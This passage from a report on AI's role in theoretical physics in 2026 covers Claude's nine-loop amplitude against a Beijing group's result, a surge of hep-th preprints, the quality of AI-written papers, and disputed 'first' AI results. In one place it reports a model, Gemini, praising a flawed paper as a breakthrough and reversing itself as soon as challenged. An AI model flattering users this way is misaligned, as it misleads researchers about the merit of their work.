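The students built on earlier work by the group. Zhenjie Li, who earned his doctorate there, had developed faster algorithms for this kind of bootstrap. Xiang Li and a former postdoc, Xuhang Jiang, had then turned many of the steps into reusable programs. The group plans to add the new method to its software package, AsymBoot, so that later projects can build on it. Song He told Han that this "infrastructure" matters more than the record.

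### Half a trillion terms

The group also obtained the symbol of the three-particle form factor at ten loops. It has 538,819,472,142 terms and would fill more than five terabytes if written out at ten bytes a term.

The number fits well with earlier counts. The form factor's symbol has 1.67 billion terms at eight loops. At nine loops it has 30 billion, because antipodal duality gives it the same number of terms as Claude's amplitude on the special surface. The count grows by a factor of about 18 from eight loops to nine, and again from nine to ten. The form factor has six letters and each loop adds two of them to every word, so the number of possible words grows by a factor of 36. The share of words with a nonzero coefficient therefore halves with each loop, from about one in 1,700 at eight loops to one in 3,400 at nine and one in 6,800 at ten. This is mild evidence that Claude and the Beijing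 group were computing the same thing correctly, though a count of terms can't show whether each coefficient is right.

He's group used the duality in the opposite direction from Dixon and Liu, reversing the words of the ten-loop MHV amplitude to get the form factor. The form factor therefore depends on the duality, which nobody has proved. If the duality broke down at ten loops, the form factor would be wrong even if the amplitude were correct. A direct bootstrap of the ten-loop form factor would test this. The result would be especially interesting if the duality failed, because physicists could learn something about why it had held for so many loops.

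This is close to Song He's reason for wanting more loops. He calls high-loop calculations "theoretical experiments". Physicists notice a relation in simple cases, then compute a harder case to find out whether it was a coincidence. He is looking for patterns that hold at every loop order, and for the origin of the exact links between amplitudes, form factors and a third kind of quantity, Wilson loops. A set of symbols through ten loops for both classes gives that search more evidence than one further function would, although Claude's function is more useful to anyone who wants numbers.

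### Running time and research time

He's group needed less than half a day of running time for both nine-loop symbols. After some improvements, both ten-loop symbols took less than a day. He warned Han that these running times exclude the theoretical work, algorithm development, programming and preparation of input data that had to come first.

The warning applies to any comparison with Claude, whose "few days" include writing and debugging the programs. The Beijing group looks faster if those days are compared with half a day, but Claude looks far faster if they are compared with the years in which the group developed its algorithms. Neither comparison is fair, and the second leaves out the decade of papers from which Claude took its method.

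Comparing the programs alone is fairer. Claude's direct calculation ran on 96 processors for a week. The Beijing programs computed the two nine-loop symbols in at most half a day, probably on more modest hardware, judging by the workstation. They also had less to compute, since a symbol leaves out the constants. Even with a generous allowance for that, the human-designed method looks considerably more efficient. It also reached ten loops almost immediately, whereas Anthropic has announced nothing beyond nine.

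| | Claude | Song He's group |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the result | Full function | Symbol |
| Amplitude classes | MHV | MHV and NMHV |
| Loops | Nine | Nine, then ten |
| Nine-loop data public | 25 September | 17 September |
| Human work | A one-sentence prompt, by Anthropic's account; method from published papers | New method and programs, built on years of work in the group |
| Role of AI | Planned the calculation, wrote the code and ran it | Tedious steps in imposing physical conditions; some automation |

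### How much of the advance was due to AI

The problem had been open for three years before it was solved twice within about a month. Claude finished before Song He's data were public, and those data were public before Anthropic's announcement, so neither side could have worked from the other's published files.

Without Claude, physicists would still have had the nine-loop MHV and NMHV symbols by 17 September, and ten loops soon after. They would have lacked the full function, which is a significant gap, but a group that already had the symbol and knew the special limits could probably have found it. Judging by what was known in October, Claude sped up one part of the problem by perhaps a few months, rather than the years that the announcement alone might suggest.

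AI also helped with Song He's result. Dixon says that GPT-6, OpenAI's model, helped the group calculate some of the constraints, while humans built the overall framework. Song He similarly says that the researchers came up with the algorithms and AI helped carry out some of the laborious steps. Nobody has said how long those steps would have taken without AI. A few weeks would mean that the nine-loop amplitude was about to be calculated anyway, but a year would mean that both results came when they did, and so close together, because models had become good enough to help.

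Some evidence favours the first answer. Jing and Li's method addresses the size of the equations, the problem that had stopped everyone, and by all accounts a language model contributed nothing to the idea behind it. The group had also been improving its algorithms for years before these models existed. Still, outsiders have seen neither the logs of Song He's sessions with GPT-6 nor Claude's. There is reason to discount both accounts slightly, because Anthropic benefits if people believe that humans did very little, and Song He benefits if they believe the same of AI. But Dixon and von Hippel, who had no reason to favour Song He, support his account by describing AI's role in his work as limited.

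Song He's group needed a series of specialists, each building on the previous one's programs. Anthropic needed two physicists, a public model and a few thousand dollars, and used none of the Beijing group's software. Its result for the nine-loop MHV amplitude was at least as good. The near-tie therefore suggests that AI was not necessary for this advance, but also that AI can now replace much of the work that went into it. People who cite He's result to play down Claude's tend to mention only the first point.

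In the third case, Dixon's group had more experience with this calculation than anyone and an active interest in machine learning, but it had not finished. Access to capable models was evidently not enough by itself, because somebody also had to decide to spend August on the problem.

The two results can be checked against each other. Anyone can take the symbol of Claude's function and compare it with the Beijing group's MHV symbol, word by word or in compressed form. The two sides wrote their programs separately and used different AI models, so a match would rule out errors that Claude could have repeated in both of its own routes. It would leave untested only the assumptions that the whole field shares.

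### What students should still learn to do

Song He thinks the most important product of the project is the two students. Jing had just finished his undergraduate degree at Ningbo University when he joined. By the time he started graduate school in September, he had helped develop a method that broke a world record. In the past, Song He says, even students who met frontier problems early had to spend much of their energy on tedious technical work. Now that AI and automated tools can take over some of it, students can start sooner on understanding the physics, building intuition and inventing methods. In his view, attention, scientific taste and judgement are now the scarce resources.

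He encourages his students to use AI, as long as they can explain the research in their own terms. They have to say which conditions they used and why, how they tested the result and what it means. He does not want them to learn less physics or mathematics, because a student needs both to judge whether an answer is credible.

Others in theoretical physics are much less hopeful. Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru has stopped taking new doctoral students for now, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). Raju and his colleagues spent about half a year collecting research problems with unpublished answers, so that a model could not have memorised them. In October they released the resulting 50-problem test, TheoPhysEval. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems for less than $3 each, and several physicists who had contributed problems found mistakes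 in their own solutions after the model's answers kept contradicting them. Raju said that he slept badly for several nights.

虎嗅网 describes long calculations as the rite of passage by which young physicists acquire intuition and judgement. If that is right, He's plan for students to skip much of the drudgery and go straight to judgement may deprive them of the work that develops it. Someone who has spent three weeks looking for a sign error knows where such errors tend to occur, and reading a correct program written by Claude may not teach the same thing.

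Jing's case is encouraging but does not settle the matter. Jing was working on new algorithms under an expert, in a group with years of well-tested code, and most students have nothing like that. He was also doing a good deal of technical work himself, at a higher level than coefficient-by-coefficient algebra. That may be the best argument for Song He's position. Physicists stopped doing long arithmetic by hand decades ago without losing their judgement, because harder technical work took its place. The plan works as long as there is still harder technical work to move up to.

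Antoine Tilloy, a quantum theorist, doubts that there will be one for long. In *The short age of dragon riders*, Tilloy (2026) writes that since about August the public models have been better than most theoretical physicists, himself included, at most technical tasks. He says these tasks include the bulk of what doctoral students used to do day to day. Tilloy agrees with Song He that the models still lack research taste, and finds them worse than the best researchers at asking good questions or getting out of a dead end. But he expects this to change, since models can now improve by solving new problems and no longer depend on human examples.

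The disagreement is partly about how long taste and judgement will stay scarce. Song He's advice is sound for a student starting today if both stay scarce for the five years or so that a doctorate takes, but they may not if Tilloy is right about the pace. Raju's pause is more cautious, but he will have to consider that a field that stops training people will eventually have nobody who can do for the next result what Dixon did for this one.

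## Peter Woit and the surge of hep-th preprints

Peter Woit is a mathematician at Columbia University who has written the blog Not Even Wrong for more than twenty years, much of it about what he considers the failure of string theory. He had spent part of 2026 counting the papers in hep-th, the arXiv section for theoretical high-energy physics, and asking whether AI was improving them. He read Anthropic's announcement with that question in mind. Woit does not compute amplitudes and had no stake in who reached nine loops first.

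Woit had a low opinion of the field long before language models. In *The Only Game in Town* (2026) he says he objects to string theory because, as a unified theory, it has made no predictions. People often take his objection to be that no experiment has confirmed its predictions. He thinks fundamental theory largely collapsed after the 1970s, when experiments stopped showing physicists how to improve it. He therefore expected AI that had learned from decades of such papers to produce more of the same. When he calls a new hep-th paper worthless, he might well have said the same if a human had written it.

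### The doubling that came from the wrong date

Woit began counting hep-th preprints in February, after the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that AI was about to end theoretical physics as a profession. She said that senior physicists with grants had long relied on students and postdocs to write mediocre papers that also carried the senior physicists' names, and that AI agents would soon write such papers faster and allow anyone to produce them. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) used arXiv's search page to check whether submissions had already surged. He found 780 hep-th submissions for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025, with even larger jumps in January and early February, and wrote that the numbers had nearly doubled.

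"Nearly doubled" was generous even to his own figures, which rose by 53% to 74%. The bigger problem was the date he had searched by. arXiv's search page can sort papers by the day their authors first submitted them or by the day of their latest version, and Woit had used the latest version, which is the default. The two searches give very different results:

| Period | By latest version | By original submission |
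|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 780 to 1,192 (+53%) | 815 to 855 (+5%) |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 659 to 1,137 (+73%) | 544 to 617 (+13%) |
| First half of February, 2025 to 2026 | 333 to 581 (+74%) | 276 to 311 (+13%) |

Jerry Ling pointed out the mistake in the comments. He had also sent the post to Philip Chang, who did the recount. In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to verify Woit's numbers. Within minutes it confirmed all of them except one, which was off by two. The agent had repeated Woit's search correctly, but Chang noticed that the search could not answer the question. He had the agent repeat the searches with the other date option, and most of the doubling disappeared. With two more prompts he extended the analysis back to 2018 and to three other arXiv sections,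 all in about ten minutes.

Woit put a correction at the top of his post but was still puzzled that there were so many more revisions than before. A commenter who signed as Other Andrew worked out that the number of revisions need not have increased. Suppose physicists post 100 papers every month. Each author uploads a corrected version within the same month and a final one six months later, when the journal has accepted the paper. If someone searches by latest version for a month two years ago, they find 100 papers, posted six months before that. The same search for last month finds 200, the final versions of 100 older papers and 100 new papers that haven't had their final revision yet. Every month in the last half-year appears to have doubled, though nobody is writing more. Other Andrew ran a simulation of this and got the surge he expected.

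In practice, authors don't all revise on this schedule, so the actual bulge is smaller and is greatest in the most recent weeks. Woit's data fit this pattern well. The search by latest version found 1.4 times as many papers as the search by original date for December, and 1.9 times as many for early February.

That left an increase of about 13% for the first six weeks of the year. Woit called it a signal of two to three sigma, meaning two to three times the size of a typical chance fluctuation. There were 928 papers, against 820 a year earlier, and the difference of 108 is within that range, at 2.6 times the expected fluctuation of about 42. But his table also shows an earlier 2.6-sigma jump, larger in percentage terms, that wasn't followed by further growth. Submissions in the first half of February rose from 221 in 2023 to 280 in 2024, then were 276 in 2025. The evidence for an AI effect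 on hep-th was therefore weak in February. Woit said that a real effect should reach five sigma, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, by the end of the year.

### From a third to a half

It took much less time than that. In August, Woit (2026) plotted the previous three months of hep-th submissions in *HEP-TH and AI*, using original submission dates and leaving out papers filed mainly under another section. Having given up his earlier resistance to AI agents, he had ChatGPT write the script. Submissions were about a third higher than in earlier years. On a base of roughly 550 papers a month, that excess is about nine sigma, so chance is no longer a serious explanation. After August ended, he added that month's figure, which was 49% above August 2025.

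Von Hippel, commenting under the name of his blog, linked to someone else's month-by-month analysis in which the surge began between April and May. He had thought it newsworthy and pitched it to a few outlets without success.

The longest count covers January to October. 虎嗅网 reports an increase of about 30% over the same months of 2025, based on a chart from the newsletter Understanding AI, and says hep-th had not grown by more than 8% in any year of the previous two decades. This fits Woit's figures if the autumn was as busy as August. If March and April resembled the start of the year, September and October must each have been about 50% above the same month of 2025 to bring the ten-month average to 30%.

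The comparison with 8% is the most useful because it allows for ordinary growth. If hep-th had grown at its record rate in 2026, it would have had 108 papers for every 100 in 2025, but it had 130. Past growth therefore can't explain at least 22 of every 130 papers, or about one in six.

### What the count can show

Woit wrote in September that the increase was "clearly due to LLM use". He is probably right, since it is hard to think of another cause that is big enough and began at the right time. Hossenfelder had warned him in February that the number of scientists has been growing for a century, recently most of all in China, and that arXiv keeps changing its rules on who may post. As Woit replied, the profession grows too slowly to produce a jump within a few months. The rule changes of 2026 should have lowered the count. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked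 output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. In October, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month.

arXiv took that step because of its other sections more than because of hep-th. Gault (2026) reports that submissions to the whole server have doubled in two years, which works out to about 41% a year. By this measure hep-th is a slightly slow adopter. The AI section grew about sixfold over the same two years, according to arXiv's own announcement as Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, summarises it. The cap didn't reverse the trend, at least at first. arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, by the count in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit of two a month affects only very prolific authors, so it probably made little difference to the hep-th figures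 either.

But "due to LLM use" can mean several things, and a count of preprints isn't enough to tell them apart. A model may have written the extra papers from start to finish, or physicists may be finishing their own papers sooner because a model debugs their code. One commenter suggested in February that authors might be catching up on a backlog, since many theses never reach a journal, partly because it takes so long to bring them up to standard. Woit replied that there are far too few theses to double the literature, though the real increase is smaller than a doubling. If a backlog does explain part of the surge, that part will disappear once authors have cleared it, so the 2027 figures should help to test this explanation.

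The count also misses everyone who uses AI without publishing more. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that Edward Witten, the most cited living theorist, credits Claude Opus in recent papers, and that Juan Maldacena has acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps AI agents running around the clock and has one of his old papers checked for mistakes every day. He says the model returns comments on nearly every one. Correcting those papers would improve the literature without increasing the number of submissions. OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription, but his account is believable because he admits that the model found mistakes of his own.

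Measuring AI use directly is harder but more informative. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Woit did not make such a count for hep-th, but from a quick look he thought relatively few submissions advertised their dependence on AI. His impression is compatible with Epoch's figures if physicists use models as much as mathematicians do but mention it less, or if they rely on them less for results. Disclosure also depends on honesty, and people who write the worst papers have the most reason not to disclose AI use.

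Software that detects machine-written text doesn't have that weakness, but it has others. *The rising tide pt1* (2026) ran the detector Pangram on about a fifth of each month's abstracts in arXiv's neighbouring quantum physics section from late 2022 to April 2026, and found a gradual increase in abstracts that Pangram classed as entirely AI-generated. Woit tried a detector on two paragraphs of a hep-th paper that struck him as obvious AI work, and it gave probabilities of 84% and 87%. The particle theorist Alessandro Strumia objected in the comments on *Looks Like it is Happening…* that many authors use AI only to fix their grammar. A detector may give the same score to a physicist's own research with AI-polished English as to a paper generated from one prompt.

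### Quantity and quality

None of these methods measures the quality of the papers. Woit skimmed the August listings and saw no sign that the papers were becoming more interesting, "rather the opposite". He says it was a quick look, and he already had a low opinion of the field.

Kevin Zhou's testimony is better because he at least skims every paper in his area, a small part of hep-ph, the arXiv section for theory closer to experiment. He noticed his first obviously AI-generated paper in late 2024. It mixed big claims with trivialities and combined unrelated standard equations from different parts of physics. Its authors had posted four such papers in a month, each in a different field. During 2025 such papers went from one a month to one a week in his area, and in 2026 he stopped keeping track. The later ones explained better why the result mattered, but in the middle they still lacked the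 reasoning needed to justify it.

Zhou had noticed that interesting papers were becoming rare and that his journal club was struggling to find anything to discuss, but he had not consciously noticed the increase in volume until Woit mentioned it. This is one reader's impression. The hep-ph counts he posted alongside it seem to contain the same date mistake as Woit's, but the impression came before the counts and doesn't depend on them.

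He also has a plausible explanation. Good physicists can get good papers out of a model by giving it good problems and frequent feedback. Other physicists can give it a small, well-defined problem and get a mediocre paper, while people without training can't give useful feedback. On this view, AI amplifies its user's expertise. The best papers may improve while the average paper gets worse, because many more users have little expertise.

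The most extreme case on Woit's blog is from July. An AI agent had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about polynomials, and about thirteen hours after someone posted it on Twitter, an author submitted a paper to hep-th that drew consequences for quantum field theory and acknowledged using AI. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, called the paper completely worthless but hard to tell apart from much else in the section. The second remark is more damaging, because if an experienced reader can't easily distinguish a few hours' automated work from the field's ordinary output, moderators can't be expected to either, and the field already had a problem before AI models were available.

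Journals aren't a reliable filter. The paper that Woit ran through the detector had already appeared in *Nuclear Physics B*. According to a commenter called thphys, arXiv reconsiders papers it has held back or rejected if a reputable journal accepts them, so anyone with a poor paper has a reason to try the journals first. Woit wondered whether the old roles might be reversed, with journals publishing AI-generated papers that arXiv's moderators would have stopped.

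Specialists could test whether the average quality of hep-th papers has fallen by rating a random sample from 2024 and 2026 with the dates and names removed. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for a decline is the consistent impressions of a few attentive readers. The harm from the extra volume is easier to see. Zhou meets senior physicists who no longer read arXiv at all, though people like them told him as a student to check it every day. He expects serious discussion to move to private channels, where newcomers will find it harder to follow.

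### The answers to Woit's August question

In his August post, Woit asked which serious advances in hep-th had come from AI. None of the 26 comments, several of them from working theorists, named an advance that had changed the field. One reader came closest, citing a paper by Matthew Schwartz as a sign of how fast the models were improving.

The theorists described AI as a good assistant for technical work. A commenter called Zohar said that it was speeding up a project that needed heavy numerical calculation, but that asking it about a conceptual confusion wastes a colossal amount of time in 99% of cases. Emil Martinec, a string theorist, had started using Claude a few weeks earlier, when his university bought a licence. He had always avoided numerical work because learning to do it well took too much time, but with Claude he could do it. He has the model read the background material, restate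 the task and write a plan, which he revises with it before they work through the problem in stages. Without that guidance it strays from the problem, because in his view it has "zero physical intuition". He half-jokingly added that it makes algebraic mistakes ten times faster than he can, which is still useful because it lets him try many more possibilities.

Chethan Krishnan lets AI write first drafts of sections and finds the prose uninspiring. He values it much more as a way into subjects he doesn't know, and he now talks himself out of ideas that lead too far from his own expertise less often than he used to. Another theorist, Moshe, similarly said that AI makes the field smaller because one no longer has to become an insider before starting to explore. He warned that any judgement of the models would be out of date within weeks.

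An anonymous commenter raised the best objection to this use. ChatGPT's explanations seemed shallow on subjects the commenter understood well and knowledgeable on subjects they didn't. The impression of knowledge deserves less trust, because a reader can only spot shallowness in a subject they know. Krishnan partly answers this by relying on the model only until he can work without it. Woit was using it at the time to clear up confusing points about twistors, a geometrical description of spacetime that he works on, and found it very helpful.

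These replies fit the submission figures. If AI mostly removes technical obstacles, physicists will finish more papers of the kind they already know how to write. Martinec expected this, including more derivative and possibly wrong-headed work. Moshe hoped for the opposite, arguing that once technical skill is easy to come by, a paper should need real understanding to be worth writing. That may work for established physicists who, like him, no longer have to compete for career advancement, but a postdoc who needs a longer publication list has good reason to use the extra speed to write more.

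In the same post, Woit gave a mistaken example of bad AI physics. He cited a King's College London press release announcing that string theory was finally testable "with power of AI", and concluded that AI agents can produce papers for misleading promotion. David Marsh, one of the physicists behind the work, replied that no agent had written the paper. The "AI" was a neural network that sped up a statistical calculation. Marsh then said that Woit and Hossenfelder had fallen for his bait, which made the press release look worse. The release may still be hype, but it isn't evidence about language models.

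### "Some HEP-TH News"

Woit responded to the nine-loop amplitude in *Some HEP-TH News*, published on 25 September, the day of Anthropic's announcement. He begins by recalling that submissions had gone up without many significant new results. He then quotes the challenge from 4 gravitons and presents Claude's amplitude as the reply to it, and so as a possible exception to the pattern he had complained about.

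He describes the run largely in Anthropic's terms, distancing himself from the company's account only by putting "supposedly" before "one-shot", meaning done from a single prompt. He then observes that the amplitude has no practical application, that Claude apparently used known methods and did not invent one, and that the calculation was extremely complex.

All three of Woit's points hold up. The last two match what von Hippel and Dixon say, and the first is true of the ninth loop, although the theory does sometimes help with real particle physics at lower loops. Woit adds that the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who has done much to promote this kind of research, never justified it by its applications. Arkani-Hamed hopes that the patterns in such results will lead to a completely different definition of the theory, in terms of new geometrical objects. Woit says he has no idea whether nine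 loops help with that, which is a fair position for an outsider. The files contain the largest set of such patterns that anyone has had for the complete function, but the first eight loops have not yet led to that definition.

Woit is more interested in how AI will affect researchers. He asks whether it will help those who work on amplitudes find new methods and insights, or will make them "replaceable by any button-presser with a couple thousand dollars and no expertise".

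The nine-loop case supports the second possibility less strongly than it seems to. The physicists who ran the model still needed Dixon to tell them whether the answer was right. Someone with no expertise would have had a file with billions of terms and no way of knowing whether they were right. The model can run its own checks, but someone who can't assess the answer usually can't assess the checks either. In Beijing, Song He's students had found a new method and used AI for some of the tedious steps, which is Woit's first possibility. Woit doesn't mention their work, though it was already public.

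The second half of the post turns to an article by Charlie Wood, published that day in *Quanta Magazine*, on the idea that space and gravity emerge from quantum information. The article ends with speculation that everything we experience exists within a dot of no size. Woit remarks that if Claude becomes super-intelligent, one could ask it whether this is bullshit, and that he would bet he already knows the answer.

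He filed the post under both "AI" and "This Week's Hype", a label he has used about 150 times, often for inflated claims about string theory. The label fits the half of the post about *Quanta* much better. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of exaggerating, and his account of the amplitude is drier than most of the press coverage. In a later update, he gently mocks Claude's next "new contribution to theoretical physics", the discovery of a computational error in an appendix of a well-known 1980s paper. But checking old papers is one of the uses Karch finds most valuable.

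Woit's readers seem to have found the subject less exciting than others he wrote about that autumn. The post drew 17 comments, while one on OpenAI's Yang–Mills announcement drew 43.

Woit was lenient with Anthropic by a standard he had proposed himself. Two weeks earlier, in *A Modest Proposal*, a post about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, he had argued that mathematicians should borrow a rule from experimental science. Anyone who gets a result with AI agents should publish exactly how they did it, including the model, the prompts and the dates, so that others can use the method and settle who deserves credit. Anthropic named the model and gave the opening prompt, the rough cost and samples of the later messages, which was more than OpenAI had disclosed when Woit made his proposal. But it withheld the programs and logs, which another group would need to learn from the run, so its account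 still falls well short of a methods section.

### Chiral fermions

A much worse example came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers at once. Woit called it the "slopocalypse" and complained that the collection was too disorganised for anyone to find anything in it. He said OpenAI had carpet-bombed mathematics to collect credit for solved problems without providing the understanding that makes them worth solving. This is his complaint about hep-th on a larger scale, but many of these papers answered questions mathematicians had cared about.

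In the next post, *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he picked out a paper from the same day that he considered of more interest to fundamental physics. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, wrote it with heavy use of GPT-6 Astra. Craig says in the paper that he proposed the strategy and refined it over several rounds with the model and outside experts, and that Astra then led the proof, which he rewrote extensively. This statement is close to the disclosure Woit had asked for in September.

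The problem is about half a century old. To define the theory of elementary particles precisely, without relying on a series of loop corrections, physicists replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points and study what happens as the grid gets finer. This works for electromagnetism and the strong force. The weak force is harder because it is chiral, meaning it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and a simple grid tends to give every left-handed particle a right-handed partner. Craig cites nearly 60 earlier papers that propose ways around this. He builds on one by Martin Lüscher, who in 1998 solved the problem for the simplest kind of force, similar to electromagnetism. Craig and Astra extend Lüscher's solution to some of the more complicated kinds, including the combination in the Standard Model of particle physics.

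Woit found this interesting for several reasons. As far as he knew, Craig had never written about the subject before and was using AI to supply expertise he lacked. Craig is a physicist, not a mathematician, so Astra acted as his mathematical collaborator and produced long, rigorous arguments. Woit thought large parts of the 123 pages read like a good human paper. The subject is also close to his own research, so another reader might have ranked the day's results differently. Woit believes that poor understanding of chiral theories is central to the field's decades of stagnation, and he has been writing notes on a related problem.

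Even so, he called the paper a modest advance. It does not show that the theory behaves properly as the grid becomes infinitely fine, and he doubted it would make real calculations possible. His main objection was that Craig was continuing a programme from the 1980s and 1990s that specialists had largely abandoned as unpromising. Woit thought applying AI to a complicated proposal "stalled for good reason" was unlikely to lead anywhere interesting, and that the deeper insight the problem needs is far beyond current models.

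Whether he is right depends on why the programme stalled. Research can stop because the idea is wrong or because the next step is too laborious, and AI is already good at laborious steps. The nine-loop amplitude is one example. Another came in November, when Claude settled whether a certain transition linked to black holes is sudden or gradual. According to 虎嗅网, physicists had set out the necessary calculation in 2003, but it was so tedious that nobody had finished it in more than twenty years. Woit does not say what stopped Lüscher's programme, and he admits that he did not try to follow the details of Craig's paper. He cites only three papers by others who attempted this extension in the past 25 years. There could be so few because the idea was bad or because the proofs were too long for anyone to want to write them.

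## Ethan Siegel's claim of a first meaningful success

Ethan Siegel, an astrophysicist and science writer, wrote about the nine-loop amplitude in late September 2026 in Starts With a Bang, his column in the online magazine Big Think. The Turkish newspaper Sabah summarised his article on 30 September under the headline *Yapay zeka teorik fizikte ilk anlamlı başarısına imza attı* (2026), which means "AI achieves its first meaningful success in theoretical physics". The account below relies on Sabah's summary, which does not separate Siegel's argument from the newspaper's own, so the headline may be stronger than anything he wrote.

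Siegel argues that calculations with many loops contain thousands of complicated terms, and that people can hardly do them alone without making mistakes. He concludes that an AI that completes one has solved a hard mathematical problem, and so has done more than imitate existing data. According to Sabah, Siegel also said the calculation was beyond human ability, which is wrong, because Song He's group had also reached nine loops.

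Sabah does not report that Siegel defined "meaningful", expressed reservations, or named earlier AI results that he thought fell short. The closest thing to a criterion is the contrast between imitating and solving. Claude's amplitude meets it, because there was no published answer to copy when Claude did the work. But several earlier AI results in theoretical physics meet it too, and people behind two of them had already claimed a first.

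### Loops in quantum electrodynamics

The summary ends with the hope that AI will next take on loops in quantum electrodynamics (QED), the theory of light and electrically charged particles. Unlike the planar N=4 theory, QED describes nature, and does so extremely well. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and loop corrections make that magnet about 0.1% stronger. Physicists have calculated this correction through five loops, and experimenters have measured the magnet's strength to about one part in ten trillion.

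Calculating the sixth loop would set a record but would hardly affect the comparison with experiment. Each loop in QED brings another factor of α/π, about 1/430, where α measures the strength of the electric force. The fifth loop changes the answer by four or five parts in ten trillion, a few times the experimental error. If the sixth has a coefficient of similar size, its contribution is 430 times smaller, or about a hundredth of the error. Rechecking the fifth loop would be more useful, because physicists obtained it by numerical integration, and from 2019 two groups' values for part of it disagreed for several years.

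Claude's method would not carry over easily either. The bootstrap depends on the many limits in which the six-particle amplitude must behave correctly. The electron's magnetism is a single number at each loop order and has no such limits, so somebody has to compute the integrals, which come from 12,672 diagrams at five loops. Collisions between electrons do give functions of the momenta, but already at two loops the electron's mass brings in functions more complicated than polylogarithms, and physicists have no nine-letter alphabet for those. An AI could still help a lot by writing and testing integration programs, but that would be a different project, and Claude's success in August at nine loops in N=4 is not much evidence about how it would go.

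### Steve Hsu and GPT-5

In late 2025, Steve Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, claimed on X that he had published the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Greg Brockman of OpenAI promptly publicized the claim.

The article, in *Physics Letters B*, is about whether quantum mechanics could be slightly nonlinear. In the ordinary theory, the sum of two states evolves into the sum of what each would have become alone. Physicists have long wondered whether nature might depart slightly from this rule, and whether such a departure could be compatible with relativity. GPT-5 suggested using the Tomonaga–Schwinger formalism, which follows a quantum state from one slice of spacetime to the next and allows the slices to bend. Relativity requires that the result not depend on which part of a slice is moved forward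 first. The article uses this requirement to derive a condition that any modified theory must satisfy.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a quantum physicist at University College London, objected in superposer's *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) that physicists had known the answer for 35 years. Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski showed in 1990 that nonlinear modifications would allow faster-than-light signals. After a few days of closer reading, Oppenheim added a more serious objection to the post. By his analysis, GPT-5's condition detects influences that act at a distance and has nothing to do with nonlinearity, so a nonlinear law that acts only locally would pass, even though the article was supposed to test that kind of law.

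Hsu replied in the comments that people still propose nonlinear models, and that theorems ruling out a whole class of theories are notoriously hard to prove. He gave the example of a model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, who believe it escapes the 1990 argument. Hsu said the model fails the new condition, so the condition may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. If Hsu is right, Oppenheim's second objection is too sweeping. But Oppenheim holds that the method does not apply to this model, and the exchange did not settle the point.

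In April 2025, FQxI's *How Good Are LLMs at Maths and Physics?* quoted Oppenheim as finding the models "pretty terrible" at mathematics close to research level but improving at an astounding speed. He calls that speed exciting in his post about Hsu's article. He also gave the article to several models. Google's Gemini 3.0 called it a breakthrough, but reversed its assessment as soon as he mentioned the earlier literature. GPT-5.1 identified that the article made no new contribution. None of the models he tried identified that the condition tests the wrong thing, and the journal also missed this when it published the article.

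Hsu has a fair claim to the first published article built on a model's idea, if we accept his account of where the idea came from. But the idea's merit is in dispute, so the article is a poor candidate for the first meaningful success.

### GPT-5.2 and the single-minus gluons

A stronger candidate appeared in February 2026, in the same field as the nine-loop amplitude. Textbooks usually give the amplitude with no loops as zero when only one gluon spins the opposite way from the others. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study suspected an exception. They looked at a special alignment of the momenta, called half-collinear, where the amplitude turned out not to be zero. This alignment exists only if the momenta are complex numbers or if spacetime has two directions of time.

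Guevara worked out an enormous expression for it that nobody could simplify. According to Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicists had tried ChatGPT the previous spring and it "just fumbled". In January 2026 Strominger took the problem to OpenAI at the invitation of a former student, Alex Lupsasca, who worked there. The physicists supplied the results they had computed by hand for small numbers of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern, and proposed a compact formula for any number of gluons. An in-house OpenAI model then derived the same formula and proved it after running for about 12 hours.

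The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand. They tested the formula against the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds an amplitude out of amplitudes with fewer gluons, and against a theorem about what happens when one gluon's energy goes to zero. Lupsasca then called the result "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". Seven months later, Sabah made nearly the same claim in a headline about another company's result.

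Lupsasca was an OpenAI employee, and one of the company's vice presidents was a co-author. Strominger, who did not work for OpenAI, was impressed but more careful about what the result proved. He said the team might have found a clever trick the next day, or might never have found one. Jakub Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* (2026), thought even the title of OpenAI's announcement, which mentioned only a new result, was rather bold.

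Anthropic, a competitor, gave the most exact account of who did what. In its roundup *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), the company credited GPT-5.2 with finding something the human authors had not. It also noted that humans had the main insight, that these amplitudes are worth looking for in that unusual region, and traced it to papers by Edward Witten and by Radu Roiban, Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich. A competitor's reservations should be discounted somewhat, but these are based on acknowledgments in the preprint, and praise from a rival is more believable. Four months later, Volovich named nine loops as the benchmark for an AI takeover.

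Von Hippel was presumably thinking of this result, among others, when he dismissed all earlier AI work in amplitudes as student-level in his August challenge on 4 gravitons. That seems harsh for a formula that three experienced physicists had failed to find. The label is fairer if it refers to the size of the step, since the formula simplified an expression the physicists already had.

### Matthew Schwartz and his second-year student

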